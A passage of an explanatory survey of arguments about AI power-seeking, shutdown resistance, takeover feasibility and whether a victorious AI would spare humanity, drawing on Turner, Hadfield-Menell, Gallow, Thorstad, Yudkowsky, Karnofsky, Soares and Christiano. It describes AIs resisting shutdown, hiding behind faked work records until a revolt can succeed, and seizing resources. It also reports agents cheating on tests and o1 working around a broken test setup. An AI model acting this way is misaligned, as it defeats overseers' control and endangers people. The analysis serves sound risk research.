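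POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onward, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. By this definition, a rich and healthy person has a lot of power and a prisoner has little, whatever either of them wants.

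The move that leads to more power is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues built a small world in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3. The first move is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because for the rest it is a longer route to the reward.

Turner and colleagues' proof doesn't cover gathering resources, but they conjecture that agents that care nearly as much about the distant future as about the present would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They say they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking takes power from others, and that their results don't prove a superintelligence would seek power.

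### An agent that is unsure of its goal

The agents discussed so far know exactly what they value. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a robot that is trying to do what a person wants but isn't certain what that is. The robot can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

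Suppose the robot thinks the plan has an 80 per cent chance of bringing the person 10 units of benefit and a 20 per cent chance of doing 20 units of harm, and that the person can tell which is true.

Act without asking: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

Switch itself off: 0

Propose and wait: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is best because the person presses the switch only when the plan is bad, and stopping a bad plan also serves the robot's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

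However, people make mistakes. If the person in this example picks the wrong option with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which falls below 4 once e is more than a third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. Overconfidence can also remove a robot's reason to wait. A robot that is certain the plan is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting, and if the person errs one time in ten, it loses 1 on average.

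Later papers extend the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any pattern of belief and human error and finds that it depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) repeats the warning about a robot that is too sure of what people want and thinks them irrational. This is a problem for controlling a superintelligence this way, since it would probably know a great deal about what people want and have good grounds for thinking them error-prone.

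Designers could deliberately keep the robot unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. In their model, the robot can also learn about the person's wishes only from the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might have reason to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

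The off-switch game's most important assumption is that the robot aims to serve the person. An AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand has no reason to ask people how they feel about sand, even if it is unsure. The game therefore describes one way to counteract the drives Omohundro warned about, and doesn't refute his argument. This approach works if developers can train an AI to serve people.

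### Desires picked at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow tests the claim that we can predict what a superintelligence will do without knowing what it wants. He imagines one called Sia, picks its desires at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices those desires would favour.

He first distinguishes what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because the money isn't worth the time it would take. Similarly, a superintelligence that would benefit from more resources might not pursue them.

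Gallow proves that in a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, such as accepting or resisting shutdown, Sia's random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. With three or more options, slight biases appear. In one of his examples, Sia has a 38 per cent probability of picking the act that leaves least to chance, against 33 and 29 per cent for the other two. Gallow finds three such biases, towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's desires and having more choices later, but none towards survival or resources as such.

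The apparent contradiction with Turner and colleagues arises because the two analyses differ in what the agent can care about. In Turner's model, rewards depend on the agent's state, regardless of how it got there. Gallow lets Sia care about the whole course of events, including its own choices. If Sia wants to calculate digits of pi, it may dislike stopping to repurpose humanity's atoms. Such desires cancel out much of the tendency that Turner and colleagues found. The bias towards having more choices later remains, and it could weigh against shutdown, since a machine that stays off makes no more choices. Gallow accepts that the two may overlap in particular decisions.

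A more serious limit of his result is that nobody picks an AI's desires at random. Gallow acknowledges this, and suggests that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. He assumes random desires because he thinks Bostrom's argument relies on something like that assumption. His result therefore weakens the argument that we should expect the worst because we don't know what the AI wants. It doesn't weaken an argument that starts from a particular kind of goal, and a company might well train an AI to have a goal such as finishing as many tasks as possible over many years.

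Other philosophers dispute individual steps of the convergence argument. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that being good at choosing means to an end doesn't require preserving that end. If they are right, an AI might have no reason to resist retraining, though it could still have a reason to resist shutdown. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the convergence argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that existing accounts don't support its conclusions about dangerous AI.

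### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that defenders of the instrumental convergence thesis often prove something weaker than they need. Power would help an agent achieve many different goals, but it takes a further argument to show that agents will pursue power, and another to show that they will pursue it so far that people permanently lose control of their future. Joe Carlsmith's well-known six-premise case for an AI catastrophe depends on this last claim. To illustrate, Thorstad says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

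Thorstad accepts that training sometimes produces unintended goals. An agent meant to water tomatoes was rewarded when few looked dry, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when placed somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks failures like these come from simple systems with crude rewards. Misalignment also varies in degree, and even an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned. He thinks nothing on record comes close to the degree of misalignment a catastrophe requires.

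He argues that language models understand human morality well enough to avoid the worst readings of an instruction. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This shows that the model knew the right answer, but it is weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for an AI that understands morality perfectly and doesn't act on it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test could presumably have explained why people shouldn't break into other companies' computers. But cheating on a test is far less extreme than overthrowing humanity, so Thorstad's point about degree still holds.

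He has three objections to the theorem by Turner and colleagues. One is that the theorem shows that avoiding shutdown would help an AI that was already trying to take over, but not that an AI would try to take over.

Another of Thorstad's objections uses a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, where the agent can count sheep in endless different ways but can never leave. By Turner's method of counting, most reward functions now favour going to Dreamland, so the danger would seem to have an easy fix. A defender can reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting as much the same and value it about as little as being off. Thorstad agrees, but then we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states. This is a good objection to reading the theorem as a forecast. The proof still holds,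 but its result depends on how someone chooses to divide the world into states.

Thorstad's remaining objection is to rearranging the rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and if those numbers were swapped, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of arrangements in which he commits a crime, but it doesn't make him noticeably more likely to commit one. He didn't acquire his values by shuffling them as he grew up, and he sees no reason to think that an AI would do so in training.

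### Some resources or all of them

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that an AI that resists shutdown and gathers resources would keep gathering them rather than stop at a modest amount, as most people do.

Yudkowsky's argument starts with training. In a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1, the program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a mistake in the test's setup, started the program itself and got the answer that way. He thinks this persistence came from rewarding the model for solving hard problems, since that teaches it to notice errors, back up and try another route. He compares it to the chess program Stockfish, which defends every pawn without having any feelings about pawns. A version that won just as often but gave up a few pawns needlessly would be more complicated to build.

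He then considers a lazy AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and never bothered anyone, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, a competitor would continue. The laziness also might not last, because a lazy AI could save itself effort by building a hard-working one.

Yudkowsky supposes that training leaves an AI with a hundred goals. If 99 of them have a limit and one doesn't, the AI can always do slightly better on that one by using a little more energy. He thinks this gives it enough reason to enclose the Sun.

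The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose the welfare of people is one of the goals with a limit, and the AI would lose 1 unit of utility if that welfare were lost entirely. Suppose each extra power station adds a millionth of a unit, with no limit. If sparing people means giving up a thousand power stations, the AI loses only 0.001 by sparing them, so it does. If it means giving up ten million, the AI would lose 10, so it builds over them. A goal without a limit can outweigh any limited one if the AI could gain enough from it. But if each further power station adds less than the last, and all of them together could never be worth more than half a unit, the AI spares people however many stations it must give up. One unlimited goal is therefore enough to make an AI want more energy, but whether it harms people to get it depends on the other 99 goals and on how much it would gain.

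The first objection is that these arguments may not hold for tasks that have an end. In Gallow's example, Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk. Bostrom's argument that an AI would try to survive applies only to goals that extend into the future. An AI whose only goal expires on Friday has no reason to keep running after that, though it may have reason to resist being shut down earlier.

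Bostrom argues that an AI could have reason to keep gathering resources even if its goal has a fixed size. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then keep using extra resources to check that there really are 32. If it is already 99.9 per cent sure and another check would make it 99.99 per cent sure, the check is worth 0.0009 of the whole goal. That is enough to justify building another computer, but only, as Bostrom says, if the AI gives up nothing it values in exchange. Even slight concern about wasting its owner's electricity could end the checking.

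Developers can set tasks with limits, but the limits in an instruction may not carry over to the goals that training produces. A model trained to succeed at thousands of short jobs might have learned to care about each job only until its deadline, or to care about success in general. It would behave the same way in either case while the jobs stayed short. Companies also have commercial reasons to build AI that does longer and harder work. They advertise that AI will cure cancer and ageing, and Yudkowsky doubts that an easygoing system could do either. His claim that developers replace unambitious systems seems right but incomplete. Developers also have reason to replace a system that steals from their customers, and most customers would rather pay for an AI that works hard on the job they gave it and then stops.

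Language models also learn from human writing before they learn to solve hard problems, and Thorstad's case relies heavily on this. Very few people want to rule the world, and most find the prospect unappealing. Bostrom himself thought that an AI made by copying a human brain might inherit human motives, although he warned that they could become corrupted in the process. Learning from text is a looser form of copying. The text also includes many villains, and Gwern's fictional AI Clippy gets its motive from them. Yudkowsky doubts that most people's lack of ambition is very reassuring, because no unambitious person has ever had a credible offer of the universe.

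### What the mathematics leaves open

The theorems are consistent with each other because they apply to agents with different goals. An agent that wants to finish as many tasks as it can will disable its off switch if doing so takes little effort and is likely to work. An agent that wants to serve a competent person, but is unsure how, will leave the switch alone. Most rearrangements of rewards in Turner's model favour avoiding shutdown, while desires drawn at random from Gallow's larger set don't favour survival in general. These results follow from the mathematics, but they don't give the probability that a particular AI will resist shutdown. Estimating that would require knowing how often training produces each kind of goal.

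The share of possible goals that would lead an AI to seek power doesn't establish how likely developers are to build an AI with such a goal. Most ways to arrange a pile of bricks are rubble, but bricklayers usually produce walls. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, but add that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. The case for worry is that developers have far less control over what a model learns than a bricklayer has over a wall.

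Turner has tried to bring the theory closer to real systems. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends it from optimal policies to learned ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related result by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli for any decision-maker that someone could redirect from one goal to another, including many that are not optimal. As *The Veto Variable* notes, these results still describe what happens across most goals. They don't settle what an AI with one fixed goal will do.

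The argument that a trained AI would resist shutdown also assumes that training gives it goals extending beyond the task at hand, and that it cares too little about obeying people to let them stop it. The AI would gather resources without limit only if more resources would always serve at least one of its goals, and if it was willing to accept the drawbacks of getting them. It would take the resources people need to live only if that goal outweighed whatever concern for people it had learned. Tests of how models behave when they face shutdown can provide some evidence about whether an AI would resist it, but no existing AI has been in a position to choose whether to gather resources without limit or take what people need to live.

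## Theoretical arguments about who would win and whether people would be spared

An AI could try to take over and fail, or it could succeed and leave people part of the planet. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales notes that most discussion of AI takeover focuses on whether AI systems might seize vast power, and neglects whether this would leave people powerless.

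*Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning and counts the speakers who use each. Twelve argued that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity, because most possible goals don't include people and a capable enough AI would achieve whatever goal it had. Four argued that the gap in intelligence would make AI impossible to control. Both arguments hold only if greater intelligence is enough to win.

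### Predicting the winner of a chess game

*Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains their comparison with Stockfish. Only someone who plays chess at least as well as Stockfish could predict its moves, but the players' ratings are enough to predict the winner. Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, has had an Elo rating of about 2,850 and Stockfish about 3,550, which gives Carlsen an expected score of roughly 2 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that as an AI acting in the real world gets smarter, it will become harder to predict its methods but easier to predict that it will succeed.

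But chess players start with equal pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what would happen if DeepMind's program AlphaZero started without its queen. AlphaZero has an estimated rating of 3,500, and a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. By this reckoning it would play at about 1,500, the level of an ordinary club player, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 would beat it in more than 99 games in 100.

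The estimate is rough, partly because programs can train for a handicap. One version of the chess engine Leela, trained to play without one of its knights, plays roughly evenly against grandmasters, so skill can make up for some missing pieces, though perhaps not for a queen.

A newly escaped AI would be at a much greater disadvantage than a chess player without a queen. It would have a stolen file and some rented computers, while people would control the armies, power stations and courts. U3 and Agent-5 start from much stronger positions because people have already given them laboratories, money and access to officials. The chess comparison therefore suits a takeover from inside better than an escape. It also leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence might discover options nobody knew existed, whereas Stockfish can't invent a new piece. And unlike Stockfish's opponents, people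 can stop the contest itself if they notice the takeover in time.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates skill at technical problems from skill at dealing with opponents who respond. An AI that was excellent at designing proteins might be poor at anticipating a government that keeps changing its plans. Anyone who describes a successful takeover has to explain how the AI also became good at dealing with opponents.

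*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives much less reason to hope that barriers would stop a superintelligence. It considers the AI's dependence on people for resources, its need for a fully automated economy, its lack of access to weapons of mass destruction, and people's ability to switch it off, and concludes that a superintelligence would probably find a way around each. The AI might hack into weapons systems, for example, or become so entangled in power grids and banks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption. People could become that dependent on an AI even if it weren't especially intelligent. But some of the paper's other answers mostly assume an AI that can overcome any obstacle, without explaining how much intelligence that would take or whether any amount would be enough.

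### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to make the case without assuming superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do roughly what a remote worker can. He assumes, without arguing for it, that copies of this AI cooperate with each other and want to overthrow humanity.

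He thinks they could succeed because training a model takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used to train the model could run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more machines and look for ways to run more copies on each machine.

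The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing the training takes. At 10²⁷ operations, the same calculation gives about 300,000 copies, the size of a very large company's workforce rather than a nation's population. They could still earn money and multiply, but they would need to grow a thousandfold to reach Karnofsky's starting point. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so 300 million of them would probably have fewer different ideas than 300 million people.

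Karnofsky grants that a takeover would be harder because all of these copies would start out on servers that people can unplug. He expects the AIs to look for a headquarters, perhaps on property that human allies rent for them, or on a company's own servers behind faked records of useful work. Until they had one, most of them would behave well, much as people who hate their government usually wait until a revolt has a chance. He also doesn't think it would be safe to run only a few AIs, because one escaped copy could multiply across the world's many idle or rentable computers.

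Karnofsky asks readers to picture a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. That would be alarming, but unlike those people, the AIs would be using our power supply.

### Whether ability brings power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the relevant measure is power, the ability to change one's environment, not intelligence. They say people owe most of their power to tools rather than to biology, and that AI is one of those tools. So they compare AI with people who are using AI, and they don't think AI would be more intelligent than those people in any useful sense.

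They also doubt that many real tasks are like chess, where speed lets a computer far outperform people. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI trying to take over by planning and recruitment would need to be very good at both forecasting and persuasion.

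In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, replied that it saw no reason to place the limit of forecasting at the level of today's best forecasters. In 1980, someone might have placed the limit at the level of professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then found a small group of people who did better, and later methods of combining forecasts did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that improvement through tools and training is what they expect. Both sides can explain the history of forecasting, so it does little to settle how far ahead of people an AI could get.

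AI Futures also dismisses the objection that intelligence is hard to define. It argues that although it may be impossible to say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew, and someone who ignored that difference couldn't predict much about Mozart or the shrew.

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly emphasize limits outside an AI, which it can't remove by improving its own design. Air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known. Self-driving cars took two decades because companies couldn't safely let them learn by crashing.

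This argument is persuasive about hospitals and airports, but less persuasive about an AI that breaks the law. A misaligned AI on stolen servers wouldn't wait for a regulator's approval, so legal limits might slow its opponents more than they slowed the AI. Physical limits would still apply, because factories take time to build and experiments on living cells can't run faster than the cells themselves.

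Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, and that this isn't particularly hard. They favour auditing, monitoring and giving each system only the access it needs. AI Futures agrees that such measures are useful while AIs are near human level. But it compares a hostile superintelligence to a foreign intelligence service, against which a good password is not much help and which has to be kept from wanting to attack.

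In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the magazine Asterisk, the two camps agreed that the world would not be normal if, within a decade, companies deployed AIs that could do virtually everything the best people can do. Narayanan and Kapoor, of the normal-technology camp, don't expect this, because they think such an AI would have to learn from slow contact with the real world. They also say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AIs become able to improve themselves. So they think a superintelligence won't arrive suddenly, but they give no assurance that people would defeat one that did.

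Slow change can be drastic too. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too quickly from the gradual arrival of AI's effects that AI is like earlier technologies. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people still lose control, even though they take years to hand it over.

### Rival AIs as a check

If AI improves gradually, many companies and governments would probably have systems of similar strength. An AI that tried to take over would then have to defeat the other systems and the people using them. The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008 about whether one AI could pull far ahead of everyone else, and people still disagree about it.

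The value of a head start depends on how fast everyone is moving. Suppose, unrealistically, that a single number measures an AI's ability and that it doubles at a steady rate:

leader's ability ÷ rival's ability = 2^(months ahead ÷ months per doubling)

A six-month lead could mean a close contest or a rout, depending on how fast ability grows. If ability doubles every two years, the leader is about 1.2 times as able as its rival, but if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as able.

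A gradual rise might also give people some warning. A commenter on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that the first AI to try to wipe out humanity could be too weak to succeed. A patient AI like Agent-5 would avoid that mistake, but somebody else's AI might not. Karnofsky also expects some warning signs, but doubts that people would act on them in time. Revolutions have warning signs too, yet people still start fighting very quickly once they think they can win.

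Rival governments might step in before anyone had won. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the fear that AI could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power, leaving its rivals at its mercy. Leaders who expected this might take preventive action. That could hold back a reckless front-runner if its rivals could tell how far ahead it was, but it could also start a war.

The usual reply to the balance-of-power argument is that rival AIs might join forces. Karnofsky accepts the argument as a reasonable answer to many horror stories about new weapons. But he thinks that if the AIs all have goals that conflict with people's and are willing to cooperate, the outcome depends on how many AIs there are and what resources they have, compared with people. A participant in the discussion of Soares's post points out that the European colonial powers fought each other constantly, and this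 didn't save the peoples they conquered.

The AIs might also be less varied than the companies that own them. Five companies with three leading models each would have at most fifteen different sets of goals between them, even if they ran a billion copies. If all five used similar training methods, the models might well go wrong in similar ways.

Still, a conspiracy of AIs would have the problems of any conspiracy. Its members would have different goals, and each would have to trust the others to share the gains. An AI that expected a small share could report the plot, especially if people had something to offer it. Another participant in the same discussion sees no obvious reason why AIs should find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people. AIs might have ways to cooperate that people lack, such as building a joint successor, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*.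 But nobody knows whether two AIs could verify the successor's goals.

People could lose even if some AIs stayed under human control. An essay on the site Imagining the Digital Future (2026) suggests that some governments and companies might keep control of their own AIs but still fail to protect anyone from uncontrolled ones, whose actions could cause war and pollution on an unprecedented scale. Having several rival AIs reduces the chance that one takes everything, but a fight among them could kill a great many people.

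### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

An AI that had won might have no reason to bother people. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence could leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* to refute this. He imagines an AI surrounding the Sun with a Dyson swarm and asks what it would lose by leaving a gap for the Earth. The answer is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit:

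π × (6.4 million metres)² ÷ (4π × (150 billion metres)²) ≈ 4.5 parts in ten billion

Yudkowsky puts the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune at $170 billion. The same fraction of that is about $77, and Arnault won't send $77 to a stranger just because he can afford to.

Yudkowsky insists he is claiming only that an AI wouldn't leave a gap for Earth's sunlight just because it would lose little energy by doing so. It would leave the gap only if it cared about something on Earth that needs light. If it did care, it could spare people even in a much smaller solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies use 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food takes far more sunlight because crops capture so little, but an AI that wanted people alive could presumably find a better way to feed them.

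People's chances of being spared would depend on whether the AI happened to like humans. Rich people sometimes pay for things that bring them no income, as when Jeff Bezos financed an expedition to raise Apollo rocket engines from the bottom of the Atlantic. But he chose the engines because he liked them, and he didn't pay to raise most other things on the seabed.

The $77 figure also applies to a late stage, when the AI already has the rest of the Sun's light. An AI confined to the Earth would give up a much larger share of its energy by leaving people their farmland. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone at this earlier stage, years before its satellites ring the Sun.

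### Paying for it

People could perhaps buy their sunlight. Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, which economists call the principle of comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries:

| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

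Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, they can swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both then have what they wanted, but Freedonia has worked only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Freedonia is faster at making both, but it still gains by making extra buns, where its lead is bigger, and trading them for hot dogs.

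This proves that Sylvania is better off trading than not trading, but not that it can earn a living. Suppose a person needs 10 units of energy a day to stay alive and can make one chair a day, while a machine can make a chair with 2 units. An AI with plenty of machines won't pay more than 2 units for a chair, so the person's daily wage is at most a fifth of what they need to survive. If the AI instead seized the field that grows the person's food, it would have 10 more units a day, enough for five chairs and much more than it would gain from trade.

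Horses were in a similar position when cars arrived. They could pull a cart as well as ever, but their work was often worth less than their hay, and there were soon far fewer of them. Yudkowsky also mentions Native Americans, whose labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on.

The example assumes that the AI has plenty of machines. While robots are scarce, an AI gains more by using them where they are most useful and hiring people for the rest, so an AI that still depends on human industry has a practical reason to keep people alive. Even if their labour was worth almost nothing, people could also live on rent from land or income from shares. Landlords do this now, but they have courts and police to enforce their ownership, and an AI with a decisive advantage could ignore both.

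### Why an indifferent AI might kill people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives several reasons why an AI that doesn't care about people at all wouldn't leave them alone. It could burn plants and animals for energy. If it enclosed the Sun, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, which could be a serious rival. He adds that an AI able to rearrange matter well enough wouldn't need to trade with people, since it could take them apart and make better trading partners.

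The energy stored in living things is a weak reason for a superintelligence to kill them, people included. From memory, Soares puts it at about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to the same area in a day, so burning them all would give the AI a one-time gain that it could match by collecting sunlight for about ten days.

A better reason for an AI to kill people is that they might build a second superintelligence, particularly just after a takeover, when the winner might still be vulnerable. A participant in the discussion replies that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person using a tiny part of its resources. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill people than to watch them. That seems right, so a completely indifferent AI would kill them, but one that was even slightly reluctant might use the guards instead.

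### How little kindness would be enough

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, discussed that possibility in a comment on Soares's post. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's eventual resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, which matters little over billions of years. With so little to gain from killing people, even a very weak preference would determine whether the AI spared them.

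Suppose an AI would have to give up one billionth of everything it could ever have to spare people, and it values humanity's survival at one millionth of that total. It would spare them, because it values their survival a thousand times more than what it would give up. Christiano points out that people care at least this much about many things. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, and humanity would readily spend more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or showing respect to gods that most people are fairly sure don't exist.

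Christiano's range includes Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion, so they may roughly agree on how much an AI would lose by sparing people, although Christiano is measuring delay and Yudkowsky sunlight. They disagree about whether an AI would care about people at all. Christiano thinks minds acquire their preferences in a messy way, and that an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that built it in many ways. He could understand someone putting the chance that it would at 50 per cent, but not at 10 per cent.

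Soares thinks that making a superintelligence care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like people, but this might not help them. Humans trying to preserve nature might also decide to rid it of animal suffering, and could end up with something very different from the nature they started with. Similarly, an AI that was mildly fond of people might replace them with a version it liked better.

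Another participant replies that an AI that had learned from human culture might respect the boundaries of other beings without being especially fond of them. It wouldn't create people if there were none, but it would leave people alone because they were already here, as it would intelligent octopuses. Replacing people would violate this value, so Soares's objection doesn't apply to it. Many people seem to feel roughly this way about strangers, but humans have exterminated many species they had nothing against, usually by taking over their habitats.

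Slight preferences can also work against people. Christiano mentions that an AI might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, might be too impatient to accept any delay, or might just not like people very much. A later participant thinks that kindness would require an AI to give up far more than most people realise, and that an AI with only slight concern for people would probably still let billions of them die.

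Christiano thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. He considers war between AIs the most likely cause. A delay of a few days would matter very little to a civilisation in the long run, but it could lose one side the war, so AIs that would otherwise have spared people might seize their land and energy. Weak AIs might also kill people while taking over, because they couldn't be sure of winning otherwise. Among the side effects of expansion, he finds rapid industrialisation ruining the climate more plausible and more worrying than a Dyson swarm blocking the Sun.

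Soares doesn't expect long wars, because he thinks one AI could get far enough ahead to end them quickly. If he is right, rival AIs would do little to protect people, but the winner would be secure and could spare them with little sacrifice. A takeover may be harder to carry out if Christiano is right, but also more dangerous for the people living through it.

### Bargaining from a losing position

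Christiano describes one way people might still have something to offer an AI after losing to it. In some possible futures, people stay in control and become very powerful. They could then simulate AIs that believe they have won, and reward the ones that treat their simulated people kindly. A real AI that had just taken over couldn't be certain that it wasn't in such a simulation.

Suppose the AI thinks there is one chance in a thousand that it is being tested, and that the reward for kindness is a millionth of a universe:

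Expected reward for sparing people: 0.001 × 0.000001 = 1 part in a billion

Expected cost of sparing people: about 0.45 parts in a billion

Sparing people comes out slightly ahead, but it would lose if the chance were one in ten thousand. The argument also depends on people keeping control in enough futures to run the simulations, and on the AI believing that they would. Other powerful beings might run simulations that reward something else. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out in the same discussion that an AI in the middle of a war might not think about any of this until it was too late.

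Soares said that a related argument, about cooperating with distant civilisations one can never contact, had always seemed to him like "mumbojumbo". He was more willing to believe that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Another participant thought that people hope for helpful aliens once they have given up on solving the problem themselves. The argument continued in September 2024, after Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight, with posts such as *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*.

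### Losing control without dying out

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt estimated the risk of death separately from the risk of losing control. He first thought that a misaligned AI that took over would have a 50 per cent chance of killing more than 99 per cent of people. In two-thirds of those cases he expected it to kill everyone, which made the chance of that about 33 per cent. He later lowered his estimates, to perhaps a 40 per cent chance that more than half of humanity would die and a 20 per cent chance that more than 99 per cent would. He called all these numbers very rough.

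He doesn't count it as killing if the AI lets everybody live out a normal lifespan and then lets human civilisation end, or if it freezes people's brains and revives them later. The enclosures in Clymer's story and the brain scans in *AI 2027* are similar borderline cases. Whether a stored brain scan counts as a survivor is partly a question about personal identity, which can't be answered by forecasting the AI's behaviour.

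In reply to Christiano, Soares said he couldn't confidently rule out humanity getting "a small future on a spare asteroid-turned-computer", but that this mattered little to him compared with losing everything else people might have done with the universe. One participant objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the distant galaxies. The participant argued that warning people of near-certain death is misleading if that isn't the likely result, just as it would be misleading for climate campaigners to say that missing the next emissions target will kill everyone. Soares answered that his post was only about a wholly indifferent AI, and that he had never claimed this was enough to show that everyone would die.

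Greenblatt was puzzled that the question would matter so much to anyone deciding whether to worry. He thinks an AI takeover would be terrible even if it didn't kill everybody, and that relying on the AI's kindness would be "totally insane."

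## Calculations of energy, factories and solar panels

An AI that set out to cover the Earth in machinery would need energy, metal, factories and a way to get rid of heat. Physicists and engineers can estimate these needs without knowing anything about the AI's mind. From them, they can estimate the limits on how much it could build and how quickly, and roughly how long it would still need people.

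### The energy budget

The world uses about 20 terawatts of energy (2 × 10¹³ watts), according to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 8,500 times as much, and the Sun's total output is two billion times that amount.

| | Watts | Multiple of world energy use |
|---|---|---|
| World energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Average output of solar panels on all land | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 300 |
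| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6,000 |
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,500 |
| The Sun's total output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 19 trillion |

The Earth absorbs less than it receives because clouds, ice and the ground reflect about 30 per cent of the light back into space.

### Covering all the land

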